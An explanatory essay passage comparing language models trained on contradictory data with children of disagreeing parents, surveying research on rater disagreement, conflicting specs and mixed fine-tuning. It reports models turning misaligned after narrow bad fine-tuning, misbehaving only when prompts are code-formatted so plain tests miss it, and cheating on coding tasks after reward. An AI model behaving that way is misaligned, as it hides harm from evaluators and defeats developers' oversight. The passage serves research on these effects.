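The penalty is 2 bits if *q* is 0.99 and 1 bit if *q* is 0.5. It is lowest, at 0.88 bits, if *q* is 0.7, so training pushes the model toward naming each town as often as the documents do. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) gives the general rule that this kind of penalty is always lowest when the model's probabilities match the proportions in the data. Those proportions don't depend on which answer is correct, so if the 70 documents all copied one mistake, the model would still learn to answer Lyon 70% of the time.

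In the terms used for parents, the result is an average of the sources' influences, weighted by the amount of text from each. The Ghent documents reduce the share of answers that match the Lyon documents by 30 percentage points, but the contradiction does no other harm.

Real models only approximate this. *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction* (2026) compared the openly available Pythia language models with people who filled in the missing word of a sentence. The models' probabilities rose and fell with the share of people who chose each word, but the models gave the words people chose too little probability overall. *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026) reports that models asked for random numbers tend to settle on a few answers. Training them on many deliberately conflicting answers to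 the same prompt, drawn in the right proportions, made them better at reproducing those proportions.

Later training can remove the mix. Developers usually follow pretraining with post-training, which uses examples, ratings or rewards to shape a model's answers and tends to concentrate probability on the favoured ones. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) notes that a model's probabilities after pretraining alone often match how often its answers are right, but that this may not hold after post-training. A finished chatbot might therefore answer Lyon every time, which isn't necessarily a fault. *Express Your Doubts* (2025) points out that someone who is 70% sure of an answer will be right most often by always giving it.

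### What a drop in fidelity can hide

If a model names Lyon in only 70% of its answers, it has become less faithful to the documents that say Lyon. Three quite different models could produce that figure.

One model, asked repeatedly where a painter was born, answers Lyon seven times in ten and Ghent the rest. Another answers Lyon whenever the question reads like an encyclopedia and Ghent whenever it reads like an auction catalogue, so it reproduces each source perfectly in its own context. The last has retained only 70% of the painters' birthplaces and fills in the others with any plausible town.

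Asking a model the same question many times would show whether its answers vary, and rewording the question would show whether they depend on context. It is harder to establish that the model has lost information, because an untried prompt might still bring it out.

### How often each claim appears

The closest test of the Lyon example is *Layer of Truth* by Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025). They continued pretraining Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on texts about 52 well-known facts, written in styles from encyclopedia to social media. Some texts gave a false version, for example that the tiger is the fastest animal. Churina and colleagues varied the share of false texts and sorted the models' answers into true, false and neither.

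When at least 90% of the texts were false, the models gave the false answer more than 55% of the time, and up to about 64%. Suppose that a model trained only on false texts gives about 60% false answers, and that one trained only on true texts gives none. If influences average, there should be about 6% false answers when a tenth of the texts are false, and 30% when half are. The actual figures were 5–9% and 27–33%. (The paper's abstract groups the 50% mix with those that produced over 55% false answers, which its detailed results contradict.)

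The share of answers that were neither true nor false mostly stayed between 25% and 35% whatever the mix, and didn't peak at the 50% mix, where the texts contradicted each other most. This resembles the share of children who took neither parent's position, and it gives no sign that contradiction itself did harm. The count is crude, though, because it includes answers in which the model garbled the requested format. The models had also learned the true versions in pretraining, so the experiment shows how contradiction changes existing knowledge, not how it affects a model learning from scratch.

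An average also may not show what happens on individual questions. Churina and colleagues found that models tended to keep one answer for a long stretch of training and then switch abruptly to the other. So the 30% of false answers may come mostly from questions on which the model had switched completely to the false answer, rather than from a mix of answers to each question. Surveys of families are similar, since each child supports one party and the mix appears only across children.

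Frequency can also decide whether a model learns a claim at all. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) pretrained Pythia models on a mixture of invented biographies and ordinary web text. They gave each model the start of a sentence, such as a person's name and "birthplace is", and counted how often its completion exactly matched the biography. A model with 410 million parameters got almost nothing right when biographies made up 30% of the text or less, but about 80% right when they made up 40%. Models with 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters also showed a sudden change.

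More training barely helped below the threshold. Gu and colleagues trained a 70-million-parameter model on data that was 20% biographies until it had seen each biography about 3,000 times, and its accuracy was still near zero. They explain that a model with limited capacity stores whatever reduces its total penalty most per unit of capacity, which for a small model is the general patterns of web text. Individual biographies become worth storing only once each appears often enough relative to everything else. Using fewer biographies at the same total share helped, because each one then appeared more often.

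These biographies didn't contradict each other, so the experiment can't show what happens to the 30 Ghent documents. It does suggest that a small model might never store a rare claim, whether or not another document disputes it. A researcher who compared rare disputed claims with common undisputed ones could easily mistake the effect of rarity for an effect of the dispute.

### Who made the claim

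Unhelpful text can crowd out useful facts without contradicting them. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models similar to GPT-2 on invented biographies. They repeated the training with seven-eighths of the text taken from biographies of 100 million other people, each of whom appeared too rarely for the model to learn anything about them. When each useful fact appeared 100 times in training, the extra text reduced the useful knowledge the model stored by a factor of up to 20. Highly repetitive extra text did not have this effect.

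Starting every useful text with the same special token reduced the loss from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2. With 300 exposures to each fact, the loss was a factor of 3 without the token and disappeared with it. The model stored more facts because the token separated the texts with learnable facts from the rest, even though the training included no explanation of what the token meant.

Later work tried this with real sources. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) put each document's web address before its text. It also tested scrambled addresses and found that the label helps mainly by grouping documents from the same source. In *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025), a model trained with web addresses needed 60 billion tokens to match the average score that a standard model reached with 100 billion. Labels for a document's quality or topic did not noticeably speed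 up training.

Training with labels can also make a model perform worse when the labels are missing later. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) used artificial languages and found that models trained with labels did worse on short prompts, which gave them few other clues about the kind of text. The web-address study avoided much of this problem by leaving labels out of the last part of training.

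These labels separated kinds of text but didn't mark which of two conflicting claims to accept. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, tested labels that came closer to doing that. They trained a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters on questions and answers about 4,000 famous people, with most of the names replaced by random strings. Separate statements matched strings to people, and each began with one of two meaningless tags. Statements with one tag always agreed with the answers, and those with the other tag never did.

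The model then trained on statements about new people, with no questions that could confirm or refute them. It later answered questions about these people correctly more often if their statements had carried the reliable tag. The difference was small but held up across 20 repetitions. Among the model sizes tested, it first became noticeable at 1 billion parameters. But when asked directly for the person behind a string, the model did better on statements with a brand-new tag than on those with the reliable one, and Krasheninnikov and colleagues couldn't explain why.

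Writing style can also act as a label. In *Formality is Favored*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) gave a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA2 model two conflicting biographies for each of 1,000 invented people, each written in a different style. They measured how often the model assigned a higher probability to one version than to the other.

| Styles compared | Share favouring the first |
|---|---|
| Newspaper and novel | 63.9% |
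| Newspaper and social media | 60.7% |
| Correct and poor spelling | 59.5% |
| Newspaper and scientific report | 50.3% |

Both versions appeared equally often, so frequency can't explain these gaps. Li and colleagues suspected that the model had learned in pretraining which styles tend to agree with other texts. To test this, they invented newspapers and made one agree with most other texts about some people. When two newspapers then disagreed about other people, with no further evidence, the model favoured the one that had agreed with other texts more often. The preschoolers in *Going With the Flow* similarly favoured someone who had agreed with the majority over a former dissenter.

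Labelling a text as false seems to do much less. *Believe It or Not* (2025) describes training models on documents that were clearly labelled as false. The models could identify the documents as false when asked, but training still shifted their answers towards the documents' claims. The tags and newspapers in the other experiments may have been effective because they had a record of agreeing or disagreeing with other text.

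### Errors that follow a rule

If two unlabelled claims appear equally often, a model might still favour the one that fits a pattern. For example, a model can learn the rules of correct arithmetic once and apply them everywhere, while it has to memorise random mistakes problem by problem. But a consistent mistake is as easy to learn as the right method.

In the single-author preprint *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) tested this by training small models from scratch on mathematical problems. In the main experiment, each of 5,000 problems appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. In one version the errors were random. In another, all the wrong solutions to a given type of problem followed the same false rule.

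Comparing the correct answer with one wrong answer at a time can be misleading. Suppose a model only reproduces the frequencies in its training text, giving the correct answer a probability of 50% and each of ten wrong answers 5%. The correct answer is still more likely than any single wrong answer. Krestnikov therefore added the probabilities of all possible errors to that of the correct answer and calculated the correct answer's share of the total. On this measure, a model that only reproduces frequencies scores 50%.

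| Errors in the training text | 86 million parameters | 418 million | 3.08 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 59.0% | 56.8% | 56.6% |
| One consistent false rule | 48.8% | 50.2% | 49.3% |
| Predictable from a digit in the problem | not given | 44.7% | 43.7% |

The two larger models come from a later experiment with a different design, so the columns aren't strictly comparable. In both experiments, correct answers had a modest advantage over random errors and none over a consistent false rule. The 48.8% is slightly low because the wrong solutions were a little shorter, and shorter strings get more probability. The advantage over random errors remained even with four errors for each correct solution, when the correct share was 36%, against the 20% that frequency alone would give.

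In the bottom row, where a digit in the problem determined which error the text contained, the correct share fell below 50%. The model may have shifted toward the false system, or it may only have been less sure of the right answer and spread its probability over many wrong ones. In a 474-million-parameter model, the correct answer still had almost twice the probability of the particular error that the digit picked out, which is evidence against the model having simply adopted the false system.

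Krestnikov withdrew several claims from an earlier version after adopting the stricter measure, including the claim that models favour correct answers more strongly when the false rule is more complicated. Models smaller than 86 million parameters didn't favour correct answers in the main experiment, though those with 12 and 26 million did in another. Models did favour correct answers over one false rule, which spoiled only the first multiplication in a problem, and he has no explanation for this. These results are from mathematics, but a second test replaced names consistently in Wikipedia paragraphs, turning every "France" into "Japan", and the models didn't favour the true version either.

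Disagreements about facts usually resemble the consistent rule more than random errors. Writers who say the painter was born in Ghent may also give her Flemish parents and a Flemish teacher, so a model can learn their version as easily as the other. On this evidence, a version would be at a disadvantage only if it were less common. When 60% of the solutions followed the false rule, the models gave the false solution more probability than the correct one in 72% of pairs. When 80% did, the models favored the false solution in 90% of pairs.

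### When the average beats its sources

Random errors are spread over many wrong answers, which makes any one of them less likely to outrank the correct answer. In Krestnikov's 86-million-parameter models, the most probable answer was correct for 52.8% of test problems after training on random errors, but for only 35.5% after training on a consistent false rule.

In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) used the same effect to produce chess models that played better than the people they learned from. They trained 50-million-parameter models to predict the next move in games from the website Lichess, using only games by players rated below a set limit. They estimated each model's rating from 300 games against Stockfish, a chess program. The models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached ratings of about 1500.

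They did so only when Zhang and colleagues lowered the temperature, a setting that controls how strongly a model favours its most probable answer. The usual formula raises each probability to the power 1/*T*, where *T* is the temperature, and rescales the results to add up to 1, much as *s* did in the formula for the children's dots game. At a temperature of 1, the probabilities stay the same, so a model that gives Lyon a probability of 70% names it 70% of the time. At 0.5 it names Lyon 84% of the time, and at 0.1 almost always.

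Zhang and colleagues prove that an ideal model at a temperature of 1 can't do better than its best source, because its answers are the average of what the sources would do. Suppose 40 of 100 players find the best move in some position, and the other 60 are split evenly among six blunders. At a temperature of 1, the model plays the best move 40% of the time. At a temperature near 0, it plays the best move every time, because only 10% of the players make any one blunder. If all 60 had made the same blunder, a low temperature would make the model blunder every time.

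The method therefore depends on sources that make different mistakes, which may be why the model trained on players rated up to 1500 didn't surpass them. The proof also assumes that every source is equally likely to supply an answer in every position. That isn't true of real text, since historians and novelists write about different things.

In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) distinguish this averaging out of errors from two other ways a model can outperform its sources. It can draw on whichever source knows most about a question, or combine knowledge that no single source had in full. Using simulated experts with different areas of knowledge, they find that several kinds of diversity in the data help models do this. A model trained on contradictory sources can therefore be more accurate than any one of them, even though it reproduces none of them faithfully.

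### Whether the other claim survives

A model trained on two contradictory answers may have stored both even if it always gives the same one. In *Where Knowledge Collides*, Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026) looked for the unspoken answer in four models with 1 to 4 billion parameters. They trained each model on short biographies of 2,000 invented people. Half of these people had two biographies that disagreed about a university or an employer. A comparison model saw only one biography of each person.

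They then estimated what each model would answer at successive layers, the steps through which it processes a prompt. In GPT-2 XL, the comparison model and the one trained on conflicting biographies both became steadily more certain through most of the network. Over roughly the last eight layers, the comparison model became more certain still, while the other became less certain as probability shifted to competing answers. The other three models showed the same pattern. This looks like mixed answers, with both claims stored and competing in the last layers.

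Pham and colleagues also copied internal activity from the comparison model into the conflicted one. At the layer where this worked best, the conflicted model switched to the comparison model's answer in 21% to 67% of cases, depending on the model. For real disputed or changing facts, the range was 14% to 43%. These figures are weaker evidence that the conflicted model had kept both versions, because the copied activity may itself have contained the answer.

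*Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reports that models more readily accepted a false statement in the prompt about a fact that never changes than new information about facts that change often. This is the opposite of what we would expect if conflicting training text left a model undecided and easily swayed by the prompt. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) tested 31 models and found that they generally relied more on memory and less on the prompt when a topic was common in their training text, and that rewording the question could substantially change the result.

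Training can make this dependence on context very strong. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, trained a Qwen3 model with 8 billion parameters on documents about 10,000 invented facts, each document preceded by a tag stating its fact. They mixed in ordinary questions without a tag, answered as the original model would. When they put a new false fact in the tag, the trained model answered simple questions as if the fact were true, without mentioning the tag, 86% of the time, compared with 9% for the original model. The trained model's scores on three general tests hardly changed, so someone who never used the tag might not notice that the model could answer this way.

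The clearest evidence of lost information comes from the models that Gu and colleagues trained below the threshold. A model that fails to name a birthplace might still give the right town more probability than other towns. But Gu and colleagues saw the same sudden change in the models' average penalty on the biographies, which would have reflected such partial knowledge. The models below the threshold had too little capacity for facts that appeared so rarely, and no text contradicted the biographies they failed to learn.

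## Contradictory values in AI training and how far the comparison with parents holds

Contradictory texts about a painter's birthplace can at worst teach a model the wrong town, but contradictions about values affect what it does. For example, it might refuse to help with a burglary in one conversation and agree in the next.

Such contradictions can enter training at several points. The pretraining text comes from people with opposed moral and political views. Fine-tuning, which trains an existing model further on a smaller set of example answers, may mix careful answers with harmful ones. People who rate a model's answers disagree with each other. Some developers also train their models to follow written principles, set out in a document called a constitution or model spec, and these principles can require incompatible things.

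### Raters who disagree

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters usually see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers use these choices to train a second model, called a reward model, to score any answer. They then train the language model to produce answers that score highly. A standard reward model gives each answer a single score and has no information about who rated it, so it has to combine the preferences of raters who disagree.

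Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove in *Distributional Preference Learning* that the standard method for training AI on human preferences combines raters' conflicting preferences by a voting rule, the Borda count. This rule ranks each answer by the share of raters who prefer it to an alternative, averaged over all the alternatives.

Suppose a user asks how to pick a lock. The model could give full instructions, give instructions with a warning about the law, or refuse. Half of the raters rank full instructions first and refusal last. The other half rank instructions with a warning first and full instructions last.

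| Answer | Rank in one half | Rank in the other half | Share preferring it to each alternative | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full instructions | 1 | 3 | 50% and 50% | 50% |
| Instructions with a warning | 2 | 1 | 50% and 100% | 75% |
| Refusal | 3 | 2 | 50% and 0% | 25% |

The reward model ranks the warning first, full instructions second and refusal last, an order that neither half of the raters holds. The warning is a reasonable compromise, much like the centre party that some Dutch teenagers chose when their parents were split between left and right. Ranking full instructions above refusal is harder to defend, because raters split evenly between the two. Refusal ranks lower because everyone prefers the warning to it.

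If the two halves held exactly opposite rankings, all three answers would average 50% and tie. If one group were larger, the combined ranking would match that group's. So two groups can produce a ranking that belongs to neither only if they partly agree.

The Borda count also ignores how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose users are mostly well off and would rather not read about a grant for low-income students. The reward model learns to favor answers that leave the grant out, although the few students who need it lose far more than the others gain.

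They also ran an experiment that allows a midpoint test. In the ratings they used, some raters had judged which answer was more helpful, and others had judged which was less harmful. The table shows how often a reward model preferred a harmful answer to a safe one on jailbreaks (prompts designed to trick a chatbot into harmful answers) and how often, on harmless prompts, it picked the answer raters found more helpful. The midpoints are calculated from their figures.

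| Ratings used in training | Preferred the harmful answer | Picked the more helpful answer |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Midpoint | 28.1% | 61.1% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

On jailbreaks, where the two kinds of rating conflict, the combined model scored close to the midpoint, but on harmless prompts it did much better than that. The harmlessness ratings taught the model almost nothing about which harmless answer was more helpful (49.5% is no better than guessing), so they did little to contradict the helpfulness ratings.

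Siththaranjan and colleagues also trained reward models that gave each answer a range of possible scores instead of an average. They then ranked answers by the bottom of the range, which penalises answers that some raters would like and others would hate. The preference for harmful answers fell to 20.3% in one version and 13.4% in another, while helpfulness dropped only to about 66%.

More recent papers disagree about what disagreement between raters means. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) assumes that each comparison has one true answer and estimates how reliable each rater is to infer it. This makes sense if a rater misread the question, but a careful rater with unusual values could also look unreliable. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) treats some disagreements as differences between equally valid views. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026)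 adds that some raters have no preference and choose only because the task requires it. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues that no way of pooling different preferences is neutral, and that models should learn each person's preferences instead.

Pooling can also hide disagreement. According to *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026), a standard reward model gives two answers similar scores when raters are split between them. A pair that divides people sharply can then look the same as a pair that everyone finds about equally good. Majority voting removes even this sign of a split. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) trained a classifier on majority labels and found it overconfident about posts where raters had split between "hateful" and "offensive". That result covers one dataset and one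 family of small models, and the paper only hypothesizes that it extends to RLHF.

### Principles that conflict

In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) looked for situations in which written principles conflict. They took random pairs from a list of 3,307 values, such as "business optimization" and "task adherence", and had language models write requests that force a choice between the two. Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered the requests, and another model scored each answer from 0 to 6 on how strongly it favoured each value.

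At least two of the twelve models disagreed significantly in over 220,000 of the more than 300,000 scenarios, and most of the models disagreed in over 70,000. Every scenario was built to be a dilemma, so these counts are a poor guide to how often models disagree in ordinary conversations. Companies also train their models on different principles, so models from different companies could disagree even if each company's principles were consistent.

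The five OpenAI models allow a fairer test because OpenAI trains them to follow the same published spec. Three models, one of them also among the five, judged whether the answers complied. All five models failed in 1.1% of a random sample of scenarios, and in 5.1% of the scenarios where they disagreed strongly with each other. Zhang and colleagues read examples of these failures and found cases where no answer could satisfy the whole spec. For instance, if a request could serve either research or harm, refusing it broke the principle of assuming good intentions, and answering it broke a safety rule.

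This doesn't show that contradictory principles caused the disagreement. Hard requests might lead models to disagree and judges to criticize their answers even under a consistent spec. Pairs of judges agreed on only 68% to 77% of answers. To isolate the effect, a developer would have to train the same model twice, once on a spec with a known contradiction and once on a version that resolves it.

### Good and bad examples in one dataset

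Example answers are easier to control, and several groups have varied the share of bad ones while studying emergent misalignment, an effect that Betley and colleagues discovered in 2025. A model fine-tuned on a narrow kind of bad answer, such as code with security holes, may start to behave badly on unrelated subjects. A version of OpenAI's GPT-4o fine-tuned on wrong advice about car maintenance suggested robbing a bank to a user who needed money quickly.

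Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 examples, changing only the mix of correct and incorrect ones. Misconduct on other subjects appeared once 25% of the examples were incorrect for health advice, and 75% for code. At lower shares the models scored 0% on the misconduct test, so the correct examples had more influence than their share of the data. But a pattern of activity inside the models that normally accompanies speech by morally dubious characters already grew stronger when only 5% of the examples were incorrect.

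These thresholds don't carry over to other experiments. In *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, Ouyang, T and Jin (2025) also trained GPT-4o on a mix of correct and incorrect health advice, but their graphs show a noticeable moral change only when more than 75% of the advice was wrong. Their written conclusion, that 10% is enough to do serious damage, contradicts those graphs. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) points out that reported rates depend on the dataset, the model, the training set-up, the choice of judge and the cut-off for a bad answer. Individual examples may also differ in how much harm they do, which *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) examines.

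A model can also get a clean score and still behave badly in certain contexts. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of them for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest for safe dishes without fish. The model never gave a misaligned answer when asked what to do about boredom on a road trip, but it gave one 8.7% of the time when asked about boredom on a fishing trip.

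In a larger experiment, they mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. They then asked general questions unrelated to code, either plainly or with an instruction to format the answer like Python code.

| Model and question | 20% insecure code | 90% insecure code |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, plain question | under 0.4% | under 0.4% |
| GPT-4o, code format | 22.3% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1, plain question | under 2.1% | under 2.1% |
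| GPT-4.1, code format | 31.2% | 43.3% |

If misconduct were proportional to the share of bad examples, GPT-4o's rate in code format at the lower share would be two-ninths of its rate at the higher share, or about 5.6%. The actual rate was four times that. The model seems to have learned two ways of behaving, with the look of the prompt determining which one it uses. The share of bad examples hardly matters within the code format because almost all the training examples in that format were bad.

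This may explain why Wang and colleagues found misconduct on plain questions at 75% insecure code, while Dubiński and colleagues found almost none at 90%. Wang and colleagues mixed insecure code with secure code, so the format didn't indicate which kind of answer to give. The two studies also used different judges, which could explain some of the gap.

Models don't always separate the two so clearly. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) mixed unrelated chat data with bad advice about finance, medicine and sport. This slightly reduced the bad behaviour in some cases, but it persisted.

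Good examples can also come after the bad ones, and in two studies this later training removed nearly all of the misconduct. Wang and colleagues took a model that insecure code had made misaligned and trained it on secure code for 35 steps of four examples each, which cut misconduct to 0.1% on plain questions. Dubiński and colleagues trained a similar model on 10,000 good conversations and still found misconduct in 0.41% of its answers in code format, about ten times the rate on plain questions.

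### Early signals and later training

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether values learned in pretraining survive. They trained four 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, changing only the text about AI. One was trained on ordinary web text, and another on the same kind of text with most discussion of AI removed. The other two were trained on ordinary text plus invented documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems behaved well for one model and badly for the other. All four then answered two-option questions, such as whether to make a successor loyal to its developers or to the model's own goals. The invented documents covered the situations in only some of the questions.

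| Pretraining text | Bad choices, situations covered | Bad choices, situations not covered |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Bad AI behaviour added | 51% | 40% |
| Good AI behaviour added | 9% | 6% |

The models then went through identical post-training. When prompted to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on text about well-behaved AI made the bad choice 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. The benefit of the earlier training therefore lasted, but the post-training didn't contradict it, since it was ordinary safety training aimed mostly at other risks.

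The post-training did contradict the documents about badly behaved AI, and their effect did not last. The model trained on them throughout pretraining then chose badly less often than the model trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure may make bad conduct easier for later training to target. When they added the same kind of documents only near the end of pretraining, the harm lasted.

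Good documents also worked when they were introduced late. After post-training, models trained on them throughout pretraining chose badly 13.2% of the time, compared with 15.2% for models trained on them only in the last 1% of pretraining. Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, found a much larger advantage for starting early. They inserted short first-person comments, based on a constitution, into about a tenth of the pretraining documents. They trained one model on the comments throughout pretraining and another on the same comments only in the final stage. The early model chose better in moral dilemmas that its training hadn't covered, by about 4 percentage points in a small experiment and 19 in a larger one, but the late model resisted jailbreaks at least as well. The two teams used different texts and tests, so it is hard to say why their results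 differ. Minder and colleagues also found that the gains shrank when later example conversations didn't match the character in the comments.

A harder test is to reward a model for breaking the principles it has learned. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, trained a model on a short constitution and then rewarded it for answering harmful requests rewritten as maths problems, or for cheating on coding tasks. The later training largely overrode the constitution. The model learned both to answer the harmful requests and to cheat, though it learned to answer them a little more slowly than a model without the constitution. The constitution still had some effect beyond the rewarded behaviour, since the model cheated less on a different kind of task. The model reasoned that its rules didn't cover the request before nearly all of its harmful answers.

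Evidence on how firmly values hold is mixed. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024) found that models trained against what post-training had taught them quickly returned towards the behaviour they had learned in pretraining. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) attributes this to pretraining using far more text than later stages. But in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026), a model rewarded for good traits lost 0.08 points on a misalignment test after harmful fine-tuning, while a version from before it was rewarded for those traits lost 0.36. The paper acknowledges that a large amount of reinforcement learning might entrench a model's behaviour whatever traits it rewards.

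### Comparing models with children

The reward models trained on two kinds of rating are the closest match to children in a mixed home. Their results were about what averaging predicts, as are those of children with one religious and one nonreligious parent. The fine-tuned models didn't average. Depending on the data, either the bad examples had no effect until there were many, or the models followed the good examples in one context and the bad ones in another.

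The clearest sign of harm from contradiction would be both positions falling below their midpoints while more answers match neither. None of these results shows that pattern, but the tests could hardly have found it. Tice and colleagues offered only two options, so a loss for one was a gain for the other. Wang and colleagues replaced incoherent answers with new ones, and Dubiński and colleagues left them out of some of their analyses. Incoherence may be the closest a model comes to holding neither position, so leaving it out is a bit like surveying people with one Catholic and one Protestant parent and dropping everyone who has no religion.

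Children may also switch by context more than the surveys suggest. A boy might say grace at his mother's table and skip it at his father's, but a survey records one religion for him. Still, he can cast only one vote and will probably feel some pressure to be consistent. A model, by contrast, can imitate many of the writers it learned from. Minder and colleagues adopt the view that post-training assembles the assistant from these learned characters and that the result may be a patchwork. If so, contradictory examples could strengthen two characters without forcing a choice between them.

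A lone parent passes on religion almost as often as two parents who agree. Theory predicts the same in pretraining, because the text has the same proportions whether one source supplies all of it or two agreeing sources supply half each. A contrary influence makes a clearer difference in families. A Catholic with a nonreligious partner raises a Catholic child far less often than a lone Catholic does. In a loosely similar comparison, Tice and colleagues added documents about well-behaved AI to ordinary text and to text with most other discussion of AI removed. The results were comparable, so the contrary material in the ordinary text did little damage. But that contrary influence may have been weak, because the added documents covered the tested situations in great detail and ordinary web text seldom does.

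Some processes that could weaken transmission in families have rough counterparts in AI training. Removing discussion of AI from the training data, which resembles parents' silence, helped somewhat, but far less than adding examples of good conduct. Many of those examples showed an AI considering a bad option and rejecting it. The influence of pretraining on a fine-tuned model resembles influence from outside the home.

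The differences between training a model and raising a child matter at least as much as the similarities. A developer can give one source more weight, label it, choose when the model sees it and train a second copy without it, none of which parents can do reliably. The developer can also change how the sources combine. Bhatia, Nayak and Kamath (2025), in *Value Drifts*, found that different training algorithms gave models different values even when the preference data stayed the same. It therefore makes little sense to look for one rule by which all language models combine contradictory values.

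A child has to work out what each parent believes, and she may follow her mother because she loves her or reject her father's views because she is angry with him. A model can learn to favour text that resembles a reliable source, but this is closer to trusting a reference book than to loving a parent. Parents also respond to each other and to the child. A Catholic mother with a Protestant husband may stop going to Mass, whereas a document in a training set stays the same whatever else is in the set.

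Experiments on models have a great advantage over surveys of families, because researchers decide which model gets the contradictory data. In a survey, parents who disagree about politics or religion may have chosen each other because they cared little about the subject, which makes it hard to separate the effect of their disagreement from the effect of their indifference.

### Does contradiction weaken control over a model's values?

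The strongest evidence that contradictory training data works the same way as disagreement between parents comes from mixed fine-tuning. The GPT-4o model trained on 90% insecure code showed almost no misconduct when asked plain questions, so a developer who tested it only that way might release it. But when a user asked for an answer in code format, the answer was misaligned a quarter of the time. Conflicting principles cause a different problem. When a spec requires two incompatible things, the developer in effect leaves the choice to the model and may not know which one it will follow. Khursheed and colleagues found that a model can also learn to justify not following a rule when a later reward conflicts with it.

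There is also a good case for variety. A model that has never read about deception may not recognise it. The models trained on examples of an AI rejecting bad options did better than the one whose training text left the subject out. Minder and colleagues kept harmful documents in the training text and added comments on them, and their models resisted jailbreaks better than one trained without those documents. Using varied raters can show a developer that a question is disputed, as long as the reward model preserves the disagreement. Independent mistakes also tend to cancel out, as they did in the chess models that outplayed the people they learned from, but a prejudice shared by most sources won't.

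These two cases conflict less than they seem to. The training text in the experiments where variety helped made clear which conduct belonged to the assistant, even when it also described the opposite, whereas in the experiments where contradiction did harm, the assistant itself gave both good and bad answers. So the evidence favours letting a model read about many values while keeping the examples of its own conduct consistent. This conclusion is tentative because the pretraining experiments used small models and most of the tests were short questions.

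### Comparisons no one has made

None of these studies includes the test that would settle the comparison with mixed homes. That test would need three models pretrained on the same text, apart from a set of documents about how an assistant should act on some disputed question. One model would be trained only on documents in favour of position A, another only on documents in favour of position B, and the third on an equal mix. The question would need at least three possible answers, and the researchers would have to count incoherent replies. If the third model gave both A and B less often than the average of the other two models, the contradiction itself would have done harm. Tice and colleagues came close, but none of their main models was trained on both kinds of invented document.

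A fourth model could train on half as many documents for A, with neutral text in place of the documents for B. Comparing it with the mixed model would separate the effect of training on B from the effect of training on less of A. A fifth could train on the full number of documents for A, written in two distinct voices instead of one. This would show whether a second agreeing source has any added effect when the total amount of text stays the same.

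Researchers would also have to ask each model the disputed question in many formats. Otherwise, a model that had learned both positions and switched between them could look the same as a model that had settled on one.
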